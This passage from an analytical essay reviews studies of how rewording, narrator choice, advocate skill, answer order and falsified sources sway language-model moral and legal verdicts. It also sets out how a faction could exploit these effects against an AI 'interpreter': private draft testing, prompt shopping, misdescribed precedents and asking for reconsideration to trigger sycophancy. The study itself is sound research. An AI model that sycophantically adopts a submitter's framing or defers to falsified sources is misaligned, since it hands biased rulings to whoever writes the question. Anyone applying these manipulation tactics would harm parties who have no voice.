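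Van Nuenen and Sachdeva call both rewrites changes of point of view, but in the second the same person is still telling the story, so most of the effect may have little to do with who is speaking. The question differs between the two versions. Someone who forgets to lock a gate is at fault if the dog escapes, but few people would call them an asshole. The model also chose among the forum's own verdicts for an original post, but among labels such as "in the wrong" or "at fault" for a rewrite. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that answers to moral dilemmas were highly sensitive to a change as small as renaming "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

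The 24.3% combines the effects of retelling the story and asking a slightly different question. A faction would control the story, but the interpreter's operators would normally write the question and the labels.

Another objection to the third-person version is that point of view can carry real moral information. A third-person account reads as though an onlooker wrote it, and a sensible judge gives more weight to an onlooker than to someone with a stake in the outcome. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a rewrite can subtly change how responsible or deliberate a person seems. Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten posts, covering all kinds of rewrite, and agreed that every one kept the core conflict, but one reviewer noticed unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8.

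Some flips may therefore be reasonable responses to a different text. Researchers could identify these with the criterion for manipulation suggested earlier, by showing the model both versions and asking whether the difference should matter. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not do this.

A faction could exploit the interpreter's habit of trusting onlookers, even if that habit is reasonable. The industrial association could write its own submission in the flat third person of an inspector's report, and the interpreter would give it the weight due to an independent observer. This would not always clear the association, since changed narration tended to move verdicts away from blaming one side and towards blaming both or neither, but it would still help a party that expected to take all the blame.

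### Changing how the operators ask

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied the instructions without changing the story. On a sample of 1,200 texts, they asked for the explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions into a separate system message, or gave the model the story with no instructions. The verdict stayed the same across three ways of asking in only 35.7% of model-text pairs.

This figure understates how stable the models are. It appears to include the format without instructions, in which models often gave advice and blamed nobody. Another model classified that advice, and in a check it found no verdict in 40% of the answers, while human readers found none in 15–19%. The sample also contained equal numbers of posts with each of the four main verdicts, which over-represented the verdicts that change most easily. For the unaltered posts in the sample, 64.8% of verdicts stayed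 the same across the three formats that gave instructions.

More than a third of verdicts still change when nothing about the case has changed. But a faction can't exploit this if the operators settle on one format and keep to it. This instability could even hinder a faction that doesn't know what instructions the real interpreter receives, because a draft that gets the desired verdict from a private copy may not get it from the real interpreter.

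### Why close cases flip most

Rewording had the most effect on posts about which a model was already undecided. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva put 200 posts to each model fifteen times and measured how widely the verdicts spread, using normalised entropy:

NE = −(1/log 5) × Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of runs that gave verdict k, one of five possible verdicts. The score is 0 if every run agrees and 1 if all five verdicts are equally common. A model that splits ten to five between two verdicts scores about 0.4. To avoid using the same run twice, the researchers calculated the score from fourteen runs and counted flips against the remaining one. Depending on the model, the predicted chance of a flip was 15–25% at a score of 0.05 and 35–55% at 0.4.

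This is what one would expect if each rewording gives the verdict a small push. When the considerations on each side nearly balance, a small push is enough. Verdicts that blamed both parties or neither were the most fragile, and verdicts that blamed only the other party were the most stable. (The ranking is more reliable than the exact rates, since the paper gives both 54.0% and 30.2% as the flip rate for verdicts that nobody was at fault.)

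Flips also clustered in particular posts. Each post had twelve chances to flip, from three trivial edits tested on each of four models. 59% of posts never flipped, compared with about 39% expected if flips were spread randomly across posts. This supports the assumption behind the ceiling on private search, that some cases are much harder to flip than others.

A faction could find the fragile cases the way the researchers did. If the association has a hundred disputes to choose from, it can put each one to its copy fifteen times and discard those that always get the same answer. It then needs to write alternative drafts only for the remaining disputes, where rewording might help.

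The average flip rates may also understate how often rewording would change an interpreter's verdicts. More than half of the verdicts on the original posts blamed only the other party, and rewording changed those verdicts less often. If clear cases mostly settle, as Priest and Klein argued, a larger share of the interpreter's cases would be the kinds where wording matters.

### Pleading innocence and citing other people's opinions

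Three of the six blame-shifting sentences were meant to shift blame onto the narrator. In these, the narrator expressed guilt, said that friends disapproved, or admitted to doing this sort of thing before. Mentioning the friends' disapproval had the largest effect, raising the share of narrators the models blamed by 4.3 percentage points.

The other three were meant to help, but one backfired. When narrators said they had done nothing wrong, the share blamed rose by 1.9 points. In one post, a man had tried to talk his girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea because caffeine had often given her severe anxiety. He ended by asking whether he was the asshole. When that question was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him, and one called him paternalistic.

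Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that the models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as a reason for suspicion. Another possible explanation is that the models reacted to what the rewrites removed. The researchers told the rewriting model to take out anything that contradicted the new sentence, so a declaration of innocence often replaced an expression of doubt. Another post lost the words "I felt bad for blowing up". A judge might reasonably think worse of someone who shows no regret, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of removing the regret from that of adding the new sentence.

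Together, the three sentences meant to help the narrator flipped 1,404 verdicts towards blaming the narrator and only 938 the other way. An association that filled its submission with protests of innocence might therefore hurt its own case, although it would find this out as soon as it tested the draft on a copy of the AI.

The sentences meant to hurt worked more reliably, with 1,931 flips towards blame and 601 away from it. A faction is unlikely to confess to anything itself, but it could find someone else who would. Suppose the association wants a ruling that people who ignore a public notice have no right to object later. It could look for a resident who objected late and now feels guilty about it, and pay for her to bring her case. Her sincere remorse might help the association get its precedent.

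Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested blunter pressure. They gave nine models 2,000 moral and 1,000 factual questions with two possible answers each, and added a statement that experts or most people favoured one answer, without giving a reason. They collected 972,000 responses across different strengths of wording and types of prompt. They called these nudges helpful if they pointed towards the answer marked correct in the benchmark, and misleading otherwise.

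On factual questions, strongly worded nudges led models to correct a wrong answer 40.2% of the time and to abandon a right one 31.8% of the time. On moral questions, the figures were 36.8% and 37.1%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models lose the ability to distinguish good pressure from bad on moral questions, a failure they call directional blindness.

The conclusion is weaker than it looks because, before any nudge, the models agreed with the benchmark's moral answers only 50.3% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. If a model's own opinions are unrelated to the benchmark's answers, they give it no basis for favoring the nudges scored as helpful, and it will follow helpful and unhelpful nudges equally often. The result might therefore reflect the choice of questions more than moral judgment.

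For a faction, the important result is that a bare claim of support overturned a contrary moral answer more than a third of the time. The rate ranged from about 10% for Llama-3.1-70B to 68% for GPT-4o-mini. But the faction would have to make a claim that others can check. If the association claims that most ethicists accept silence as consent, the residents can ask which ones. If the claim is true, the interpreter might reasonably give it some weight.

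### Telling the story first

More important for a faction, each forum post gives only one side of the quarrel. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ELEPHANT, a benchmark that measures how far models protect the asker's self-image. The eight models tested accepted the asker's framing of a problem in 90% of their answers, compared with 60% for human advisers. They also cleared the narrator in 42% of the posts where the forum had found the narrator at fault.

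ELEPHANT's both-sides test examines this more directly. It pairs a post whose author the forum cleared with a version told by the other party, then counts how often a model clears both narrators. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) gives an example. In the original post, a 15-year-old is angry with their mother for going to a sports bar without making dinner. In the other version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to go out for "a much-needed night" with her coworkers. According to van Nuenen and Sachdeva, Cheng and colleagues found that models cleared both narrators in nearly half of cases.

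Klem and Peters ran the test on newer models, using 1,000 pairs of stories. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both narrators in 82.3% of pairs when they used the programming interface for developers, but in only 43.0% when they used the public chat website. ChatGPT-5.3's rate was instead 24.2 percentage points higher on the website. So this tendency is still strong in models from 2026. What is nominally the same model can also give very different verdicts through the two routes, which is a problem for a faction that tests its case through one and submits it through the other.

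Clearing both narrators isn't always inconsistent. The models could only say whether the narrator was at fault, so a model that thought neither party had done wrong would have to clear both. The second version may also contain new information. A mother who badly needed a night out has a somewhat better excuse than one who simply went for drinks. The test therefore overstates how often models change sides only because the narrator has changed.

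Even with that discount, this may be the most useful effect for a faction. It is large, appears in models from several developers, and predictably favours whoever writes the submission. A faction doesn't need a private copy of the interpreter to exploit it. In the flood-barrier case, the association described the dispute to the interpreter, and nobody presented the farmers' side.

Telling the story gives a narrator an advantage, even though justifying herself backfires. She gains by choosing what to mention and what to call it, but may lose some of that gain if she ends by defending herself.

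### Choosing between yes and no

People tend to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder tested language models for this bias using pairs of stories in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-making* (PNAS, 2025). Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *OMIT the Action* that the study found a stronger omission bias in models than in humans, though it used only 13 pairs. Kim and Flanigan report that it also found yes-no framing effects that could flip a model's moral decision.

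Lee and colleagues built a larger test with 218 pairs. In one pair, a friend could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend is waiting for your instruction, and the question is whether you will give it. In the second, he will go ahead unless you stop him, and the question is whether you will. A model that answers no to both is consistent about doing nothing but inconsistent about what should happen to the deer, which lives in the first version and dies in the second.

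The share of pairs with two "no" answers ranged from 6.3% for Gemini-2.0-Flash to 55.0% for Gemma-3-12B. These rates are inflated because Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas on which moral theories disagreed. The average across models was 30% for the selected set, compared with about 17% in random samples from their full collection. Doing nothing always meant answering no, so the test can't separate a preference for inaction from a habit of saying no. The bias also isn't universal, since Gemini-2.0-Flash answered yes to both versions in 22.7% of pairs.

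If an interpreter did lean towards inaction, a faction would want its preferred outcome to happen by default. The association could ask whether the interpreter will stop a plant that is due to open in March, instead of whether it will permit one. The association might start building before it asks, so that the plant really is due to open.

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, changed less of the text. They gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, including one about a poor repairman whose daughter needs surgery and who could easily rob a store. Some prompts proposed that "he should rob the store" and others that he should not, and the model had to agree or disagree. They counted agreement with the first proposal and disagreement with the second as support for the robbery. They also used two more complicated phrasings and collected about 27,000 responses in total.

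Four small models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters each, supported the proposed actions 24% of the time when Elkins and Chun worded the statements positively and 77% when the wording was negative. The models disagreed with about three-quarters of the statements with either wording. Support changed much less on average among commercial models. From positive to negative wording, it rose from 25% to 34% among American models and fell from 37% to 21% among Chinese ones.

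Elkins and Chun then had two people read 198 of the responses. Of those the scoring had counted as support, 38% did not really support the action. In many of them, the model had picked one answer and then argued for the opposite. Using the human readings, Elkins and Chun estimated genuine support across all the models at 34% under the positive wording and 26% under the negative one. Most of the large swing in the small models therefore seems to come from forcing them to agree or disagree.

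However, an interpreter that issued its rulings in this form would have the same problem. Followers might act on the stated verdict even if the reasoning contradicted it, and a faction could cite whichever part suited it.

Negative wording would not reliably help an interest group. In a dilemma about whether a soldier should obey an order to fire on a building that probably sheltered both terrorists and civilians, the negative wording raised measured support for firing from 50% to 88% among American models and lowered it from 48% to 25% among Chinese ones. Averages over many dilemmas and models hide these opposite shifts, so the group would have to test its own question on the interpreter itself or on a very similar system.

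Elkins and Chun had no human comparison group, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not test how often people change their verdicts on the reworded posts. People might change their verdicts on some of these texts too. The evidence that models are worse than humans is therefore limited mainly to omission bias and acceptance of the asker's framing.

### Carrying results over to other and newer models

A faction without a copy of the interpreter would have to practise on another model. Even before any rewording, pairs of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's four models agreed on a post only about 71% of the time on average. This figure doesn't show how often a draft that changes one model's verdict also changes another's, which is what the faction would most like to know.

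On posts where at least one model changed its verdict, rewording raised the average agreement between models by 1.8 points. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva take this to mean that many flips bring an outlier into line with the other models. If they are right and the pattern carries over to the interpreter, the association may find it easier to change the interpreter's verdict when most other models already favour its side than when they reject it.

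The models in several of these studies are also old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may answer more consistently. Some evidence supports this. In each of the three model families that Lee and colleagues compared, the larger model answered no to both versions less often than the smaller one. For Llama-3.1, the rate fell from 49.1% to 11.0%. In Elkins and Chun's experiment, the version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering was less than half as sensitive to framing as the version that does not.

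Improvement in general ability may not be enough to stop framing from changing a model's moral answers. Kim and Flanigan found that models with better factual knowledge resisted misleading nudges better on factual questions but not on moral ones, although the models scored near chance on the moral questions, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. All 16 models that Elkins and Chun tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, shifted with framing by more than chance would explain. For DeepSeek, at least through the programming interface, the rates that Klem and Peters measured in 2026 were no lower than the "nearly half" found in the earlier both-sides test. It would be a mistake either to apply GPT-4.1's flip rates to a future interpreter or to assume that a future interpreter won't flip at all.

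These researchers all chose their rewordings in advance and applied them to every case, so the published rates don't measure what a faction could gain by revising its drafts. The rates also include flips in both directions, while a faction would care only about those in its favour.

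## Experiments on AI judges: advocates' skill and the wording of legal questions

Each of those Reddit posts gave one person's account of a quarrel, with no reply. An interpreter that heard both sides should be harder to steer, because the association would have to out-argue the residents. Most of the evidence on how far better arguments can sway an AI judge comes from law, where researchers can give a language model real disputes that divided competent judges, along with arguments for each side.

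A hard legal case is a reasonable stand-in for a contested moral ruling because in both, it is unclear how a shared text applies, and more than one answer is defensible. But lawyers largely agree on which kinds of argument are legitimate, and followers of a moral code might not.

### Giving one side a better advocate

For *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) chose 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) acted as advocates. Each wrote ten arguments for each side of every case, 1,200 in all. The instructions limited each argument to 300 words and required it to be honest and faithful to the facts.

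Suttle and Lillis ran about 24,000 trials on 20 AI judge set-ups, some of which used the same model with different amounts of reasoning. In each trial, the judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates. They assigned the advocates to sides at random, so none had better cases on average. Each advocate would therefore win about half the time if the judge ignored the arguments.

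They measured persuadability, meaning how far the verdict depends on who argues a side, as

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins against each other and n is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, p is 50/200, or 0.25. It is 0 if they win equally often and 0.5 if one always wins.

Some advocates won more often than others with every judge. Averaged over the six pairs of advocates, the more successful one won between 58% and 70% of the time, depending on the judge. In the most uneven pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the more successful advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

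The averages slightly exaggerate the effect. The formula ignores which advocate won more often, so chance can only raise the score. With about 100 trials per pair, a judge that decided at random would score about 0.04, as if the better advocate won 54% of the time. The effects were statistically significant for every judge, but 15 cases is a small sample.

The merits of a case still mattered, since the large commercial models favored one party to a statistically significant degree in 11 to 13 of the 15 cases, even though the advocates kept changing.

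The table gives results for six of the judges. The first two columns come from trials in which the advocates had seen only the facts and the legal question. The last two come from follow-up experiments, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro.

| Judge | Average persuadability | Better advocate's wins, most uneven pairing | Verdict changed by unopposed argument | Verdict changed by reversing the order |
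|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 0.10 | 73% | 11% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1, more reasoning | 0.11 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning | 0.11 | 67% | 7% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 0.19 | 90% | 76% | 16% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 0.20 | 82% | 93% | 26% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 0.09 | 63% | 82% | 58% |

A low persuadability score isn't always good. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest score of the 20, but it also changed its verdict in most trials when the two sides swapped places. It probably couldn't tell strong arguments from weak ones, so being the better advocate didn't help much.

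Suttle and Lillis did not test human judges. They say the right comparison would be with senior lawyers and judges, and that most earlier studies compared models with paid survey respondents. Good barristers presumably win more often than bad ones before human judges too, since clients pay more for them. The experiment therefore shows that better advocacy sways AI judges, but not whether it sways them more than human judges.

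### When a weak opponent is worse than none

In one follow-up experiment, each judge first decided a case without any arguments, then received the same case with an argument by GPT-5.1 for the side it had rejected and none for the other side. The smaller models mostly changed their decisions, while the large commercial ones rarely did.

Contrary to what one would expect, the large commercial models appear to have been easier to sway as judges when an opponent answered the advocate than when nobody did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in only 11% of the one-sided trials. In the two-sided trials with Claude as judge, GPT-5.1 beat GPT-4o 73% of the time. GPT-5.1 would have argued for the side Claude already preferred in about half of these trials, so even if it won all of those, it must have won at least 46% of the rest. The same calculation with GPT-5.1 as judge gives at least 44%, compared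 with 17% in the one-sided trials.

Suttle and Lillis don't make this comparison, and it rests on roughly a hundred two-sided trials per judge over the same 15 cases. If the difference is real, one explanation is that a judge given a single brief infers the other side's arguments, while a judge given two may treat the weak brief as that side's best case.

The residents might then do worse with a cheap, clumsy brief than with none. The association could exploit this by encouraging an inept group to oppose it before a competent one does.

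In another version of the one-sided experiment, the judge saw its own earlier decision before it read the opposing argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then changed its verdict 55% of the time, up from 11%, while GPT-5.1's rate fell from 17% to 11%. Suttle and Lillis attribute Claude's behaviour to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that can result from training a model to be helpful. If the interpreter had this weakness, an association that lost its case would do better to ask it to reconsider in the same conversation than to seek a fresh hearing.

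### Which side the judge reads first

Suttle and Lillis also reran the trials between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o with the parties and their arguments in reverse order. Depending on the judge, this changed the verdict in 11% to 58% of trials.

Eight of the 20 set-ups showed a statistically significant preference for one position, three for the first party and five for the second. An association that always put its own side first would gain an advantage with DeepSeek's reasoning model but put itself at a disadvantage with Mistral Small, which chose the first party only 35% of the time.

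Some of these changes are random. Suttle and Lillis compare them with how often each judge gave its usual answer without reading any arguments, and conclude that reversing the order nearly always had a much larger effect than noise. But this comparison can understate the noise. Gemini 3.1 Pro with more reasoning gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so two runs on identical text would disagree 8% to 15% of the time, depending on whether the unusual answers cluster in a few cases. Its 11% rate of change after the reversal could therefore be pure noise.

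For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with more reasoning, the same calculation gives 3% to 6%, well below the 18% that Suttle and Lillis observed. So order seems to affect some of the best judges but may not affect others.

### What the better advocates did better

An advocate can win by raising a good point that the judge would have missed, which helps the judge decide well. But an advocate can also win by making the same points as everyone else in more persuasive prose, and this helps only the client.

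To test whether strong advocates won mainly by finding better points, Suttle and Lillis had half of the arguments written by advocates who had read a summary of the arguments in the real case. If they did, the summary should have helped weak advocates catch up. Persuadability fell in 14 of the 20 set-ups, but the differences were small and none was statistically significant. Strong advocates kept most of their advantage even when their opponents had the same material.

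They then made GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against themselves, letting only one side read the real arguments. The better-informed side won more often before each of four judges, with win rates from 51% to 68%. The substance of the arguments therefore made some difference, and it seemed to help GPT-4o more than GPT-5.1.

Results by country are harder to interpret. Suttle and Lillis reasoned that models know American law better than Irish law, so if substance matters, good advocates should have a bigger advantage in American cases. Persuadability was indeed lower for Irish cases than for American ones in 34 of 40 comparisons. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with more reasoning, it was 0.07 for Ireland and 0.20 for the United States when the advocates had seen only the facts. But with about 33 trials per pair in each country, chance alone would produce a score of about 0.07. The choice of advocate may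 hardly have mattered in the five Irish cases, perhaps because they happened to be more one-sided.

Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments and picked the argument in each pair that was more likely to persuade a judge. Both ranked GPT-5.1 first overall, as the AI judges did. But neither ranked GPT-4o last, although the AI judges consistently found it the least persuasive. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, so their choices are a weak standard for evaluating the AI judges.

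A faction could use some of the judges' preferences even if nobody could explain them. Gemini 3 Pro tended to favour the advocate who made fewer arguments, while all four Qwen set-ups favoured the one who made more. Most judges favoured submissions that opened with a precedent, but Gemini 3 Pro disfavoured them. These are correlations, and advocates may open with a precedent only when they have a strong one.

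### Rewording the legal question

Suttle and Lillis asked their judges to decide in the same way every time. In the flood-barrier submission, the association argued its case and also wrote the question it wanted answered.

Some scholars and judges have proposed asking language models how ordinary people would understand a disputed word in a contract or statute. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, reply that the models are not yet fit for use in judicial chambers. Jonathan Choi, a legal scholar, took five interpretive questions that supporters had used and tested 2,000 paraphrases of each. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, report that he found the answers varied considerably with wording, across several models and ways of reading their answers. Choi's design is closer to a private search than most experiments are, because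 it tries many wordings on a few disputes.

Purushothama and colleagues instead tried a few wordings on many disputes, asking 15 models about 138 insurance scenarios in nine ways each. One scenario asked whether cover for damage to a car's "accessories" includes a satnav that was in the car during an accident. Some versions swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", some asked whether the person was *not* covered, and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement.

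A model gave the same answer to all nine versions of the question in only 9 of 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. When the wording changed from "do you agree that he is covered" to "do you agree that he is not covered", the share of answers finding him covered shifted by 46 percentage points for the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Purushothama and colleagues warn that parties could go "prompt shopping", rewording the question until they get the answer they want.

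These figures probably overstate the danger from a modern interpreter. Most of the models were small or old, and three of them gave the same answer to the plain yes-no question in all 138 scenarios. The researchers also read each verdict from the probabilities of the first word, so the models could not reason before answering. A model that says yes when asked whether it *disagrees* that someone is *not* covered may have misread the negatives without changing its view of the policy. Four awkward wordings of the question produced two-thirds of the minority answers.

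Even without those four versions, answers were unanimous in only a third of the combinations. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, gave the same verdict on at least eight of the nine versions in 68 of the 138 scenarios, or about half.

The scenarios came from an earlier survey of over 1,300 people, so Purushothama and colleagues could compare the models with human opinion. GPT-4's answers to the plain yes-no question matched the human majority in 83% of scenarios at best, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". The comparison doesn't show that people are less affected by wording than the models, because the survey respondents didn't see all nine wordings.

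### Asking the same question twice

A model's verdict on a hard legal case can also change from one run to the next. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) summarized 500 US federal appeals that had divided the judges and asked each of three models to decide every case 20 times. Even with settings meant to remove randomness, Claude 3.5 gave conflicting verdicts on 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

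This test is strict, since a single differing answer in 20 runs counts as instability. The models also date from 2024. The newer judges that Suttle and Lillis tested without arguments gave their usual answer between 71% and 97% of the time. That is a different measure, but it indicates that answers to hard cases still vary between runs.

A legal expert who reviewed pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound legal analysis in any of them. The model had just weighed the considerations differently. Readers would therefore find it hard to tell from an interpreter's reasons alone that its ruling might have gone the other way. If the association could quietly refile a case until it won, the winning ruling would seem as well reasoned as the earlier rulings against it.

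Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that the questions that got inconsistent answers mostly differed from model to model. The correlations between models were only 0.12 to 0.18, although all three models answered 24 of the questions inconsistently, about twice as many as expected by chance. Practising on a different model would give a faction only limited help in finding the cases that the interpreter answers inconsistently.

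The models also agreed with one another 70–79% of the time but with the courts only 46–54% of the time. One explanation Blair-Stanek and Van Durme consider is that the case summaries favored one side in each case. Another AI model had written them, with instructions to present both sides equally strongly. If even those summaries were slanted, a summary written by one of the parties could be much more slanted without containing a false statement.

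### Trusting a false source

A submission can also include legal texts and earlier rulings. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, tested how models respond when such texts are wrong. They wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one piece of European Union law affects another, such as whether a new regulation repeals an old one. The models answered with no documents, with the true documents and with versions that another model had subtly altered. The other model changed details such as dates, exceptions and links between laws, without stating a wrong answer outright.

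| Model | No documents | True documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

With altered documents, the two larger models scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the alterations drew them towards particular wrong answers. GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller relative of the model in the table, scored 88.4% with the true documents and 35.7% when the researchers altered only a fifth of the passages.

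Molfetta and colleagues call this deference "citation sycophancy" and suggest that larger models are more prone to it because they are better at rationalising whatever they read. But the deference may have been reasonable. A judge should normally trust what looks like the official text over her own memory, since the law may have changed. The models were allowed to discount misleading material, but they had no independent copy of the text to check. The larger models may have done worse because they followed the false text more accurately.

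The experiment tested false sources, not claims of rank, so it doesn't show what would happen if the association introduced its author as an eminent ethicist. Altering a text also goes beyond framing, because it changes what the judge believes the facts are. But the association could get the same effect more subtly by describing the flood-barrier ruling as covering "any project with three months' notice". If the interpreter relied on that description without checking the ruling, it would be judging from a false version of a source, much as these models were.

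### A judge that ignores sympathy

Other evidence suggests that AI judges may resist one kind of influence better than people do. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had already tested on 31 US federal judges. The experimenters varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent.

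Sympathy influenced the human judges, while precedent had little effect on them. GPT-4o, like law students in the same experiment, followed precedent and was little affected by sympathy. Posner and Saran tried to make it behave more like the judges, including by telling it to take sympathy into account. According to their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), its responses acknowledged the sympathetic details and then dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

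This is a single case and a single model from 2024, but it counts against the idea that language models are easier to sway than people in every respect. It is also compatible with the results on advocacy. GPT-4o could resist sympathy by identifying irrelevant material and ignoring it, but a skilled brief consists almost entirely of relevant material. It explains why an awkward precedent doesn't apply, or which phrase in the statute decides the matter. A judge has to weigh such points to do its job, and the better advocate has more influence over how it weighs them.

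The association would therefore waste its effort describing how much its founder loves the town. It would do better to explain why the flood-barrier ruling depended on the length of the notice and not on how many people had objected privately. The association paid for the flood-barrier case hoping that the interpreter would follow precedent faithfully.

AI judges' resistance to sympathy may not carry over from legal cases to moral disputes, because law often requires a judge to disregard a person's character or suffering, while a moral code may treat both as relevant. The models that judged Reddit quarrels responded to remorse and to friends' disapproval.

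### What money can buy

Suppose the association's brief is as good as GPT-5.1's, the residents' is as good as GPT-4o's, and the interpreter responds as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. In 20 disputes like the ones in the experiment, with each side equally likely to have the better case, the association would expect to win about 15 instead of 10.

The formal models of competing advocates can't explain this advantage. In those models, rivalry is a way to get the facts in front of the judge. Here both advocates had the same facts from the start, and the outcome still depended on who wrote the argument.

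In human courts, a large organisation can hire lawyers whom its opponents can't afford. AI advocates could narrow this gap, because a 300-word brief from a commercial model costs very little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were about equally persuasive in most of the trials, so residents who used one could argue about as persuasively as an association that used the other. Experiments on debate address the separate question of whether argument between equally capable AI advocates leads judges to better answers.

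Even if both sides had the same advocate, the contest would be unequal if only one side could test its arguments beforehand. Suttle and Lillis drew each argument at random from those the advocate had written, whereas the association would test arguments privately and file the one that did best. In the experiment, a neutral third party wrote the statement of facts, but the association would write its own.

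## How litigants and believers have steered human interpreters

Litigants have long picked their judges, arranged their disputes and drafted the questions that courts answer, though they have never been able to rehearse on a copy of the judge. Religious believers have done similar things with their scholars. Courts and scholars responded by adopting rules, some of which worked better than others.

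### Picking the judge

The United States has 94 federal trial districts, many of them split into divisions so that people in a large state can reach a courthouse. Some divisions have only one judge. Mead's *Ending Judge-Shopping in Cases Challenging Federal Law* explains that this sometimes let Texas pick the specific judge for its lawsuits against federal agencies. Judge shopping is a kind of forum shopping, the practice of choosing the court, judge or other authority most likely to give the wanted answer.

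In Amarillo, every new case goes to Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk, a Trump appointee, according to KERA's *North Texas federal court won't adopt guidelines to curb judge shopping* (2024). In April 2023 he suspended the federal approval of mifepristone, an abortion pill. The Supreme Court put his order on hold within weeks, and in June 2024 it rejected the lawsuit because the plaintiffs had no standing to sue.

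Counts of such filings are rough. The Texas attorney general and conservative activists brought "dozens of cases" against Biden administration policies in divisions with one judge or only a few, according to Civicas' *Federal courts move against judge shopping*. Law & Crime reports at least seven in the Victoria division. These figures suggest the tactic was common, but they don't show how much it helped the plaintiffs, since a randomly chosen judge might have decided some of the cases the same way.

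In March 2024 the Judicial Conference (2024), which makes policy for the federal courts, advised districts to assign certain civil suits among judges across the whole district. The policy covers suits that seek to block or compel enforcement of a law statewide or nationwide. The Conference's secretary, Judge Robert Conrad, said in a U.S. Courts announcement that the Conference had strongly supported random assignment since 1995.

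But the policy was only advice. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Judicial Conference issues policy regarding random assignment of judges* (2024), Republican senators wrote to the chief judge of every district asking them to ignore it, arguing that a federal statute leaves case assignment to the districts. The Northern District of Texas, which includes Amarillo, decided within weeks to change nothing. Its chief judge told Senator Chuck Schumer that the district was too large for random assignment to be practical. Schumer replied that the policy covered only some civil cases, which should make it easier to apply.

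ABA Journal's *'Venue Is Not a Continental Breakfast'* reports that one judge in that district tried to deal with the problem himself by transferring a case elsewhere just as his court was rejecting the policy. The federal appeals court later undid the transfer.

Random assignment seems to have worked better for patents. A single judge in Waco had attracted a large share of the country's patent cases until his chief judge used his power to have them distributed at random. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel, in *Guidance for Courts Intended to Avoid "Judge Shopping"*, thinks this solved the problem, though it gives no data.

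Politicians' views of random assignment have depended on whom it would help. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, asked the Judicial Conference in 2021 to deal with judge shopping in patent cases, but in 2024 he opposed its policy on random assignment. By July 2026, with Trump in office again, another Republican senator, Eric Schmitt, had proposed making random assignment compulsory. In *GOP senator unveils BOASBERG Act to stop 'rogue' judges*, Miller (2026) reports that Schmitt's bill would also bar chief judges from influencing who hears high-profile disputes. In *GOP Bill To Curb Judge Shopping May Have Limited Effect*, Bublé (2026) reports that court observers expected the bill to change little.

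### Drawing again

Random assignment stops litigants from choosing their judge only if they have to accept the one they draw. In Chicago's federal court, trademark and copyright owners often sue dozens or hundreds of online sellers at once, listing them in an attachment called Schedule A. Some judges allow this and others don't. *Judge Shopping & Schedule A* (Fackrell, 2026) describes how plaintiffs who draw an unfavourable judge drop all but one of the sellers and sue the rest in a new case, which goes to another random judge. Some repeat this until they get a judge they like.

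If a third of the judges are friendly, a plaintiff who files four times has about an 80% chance of drawing a friendly one at least once (1 − (2/3)^4).

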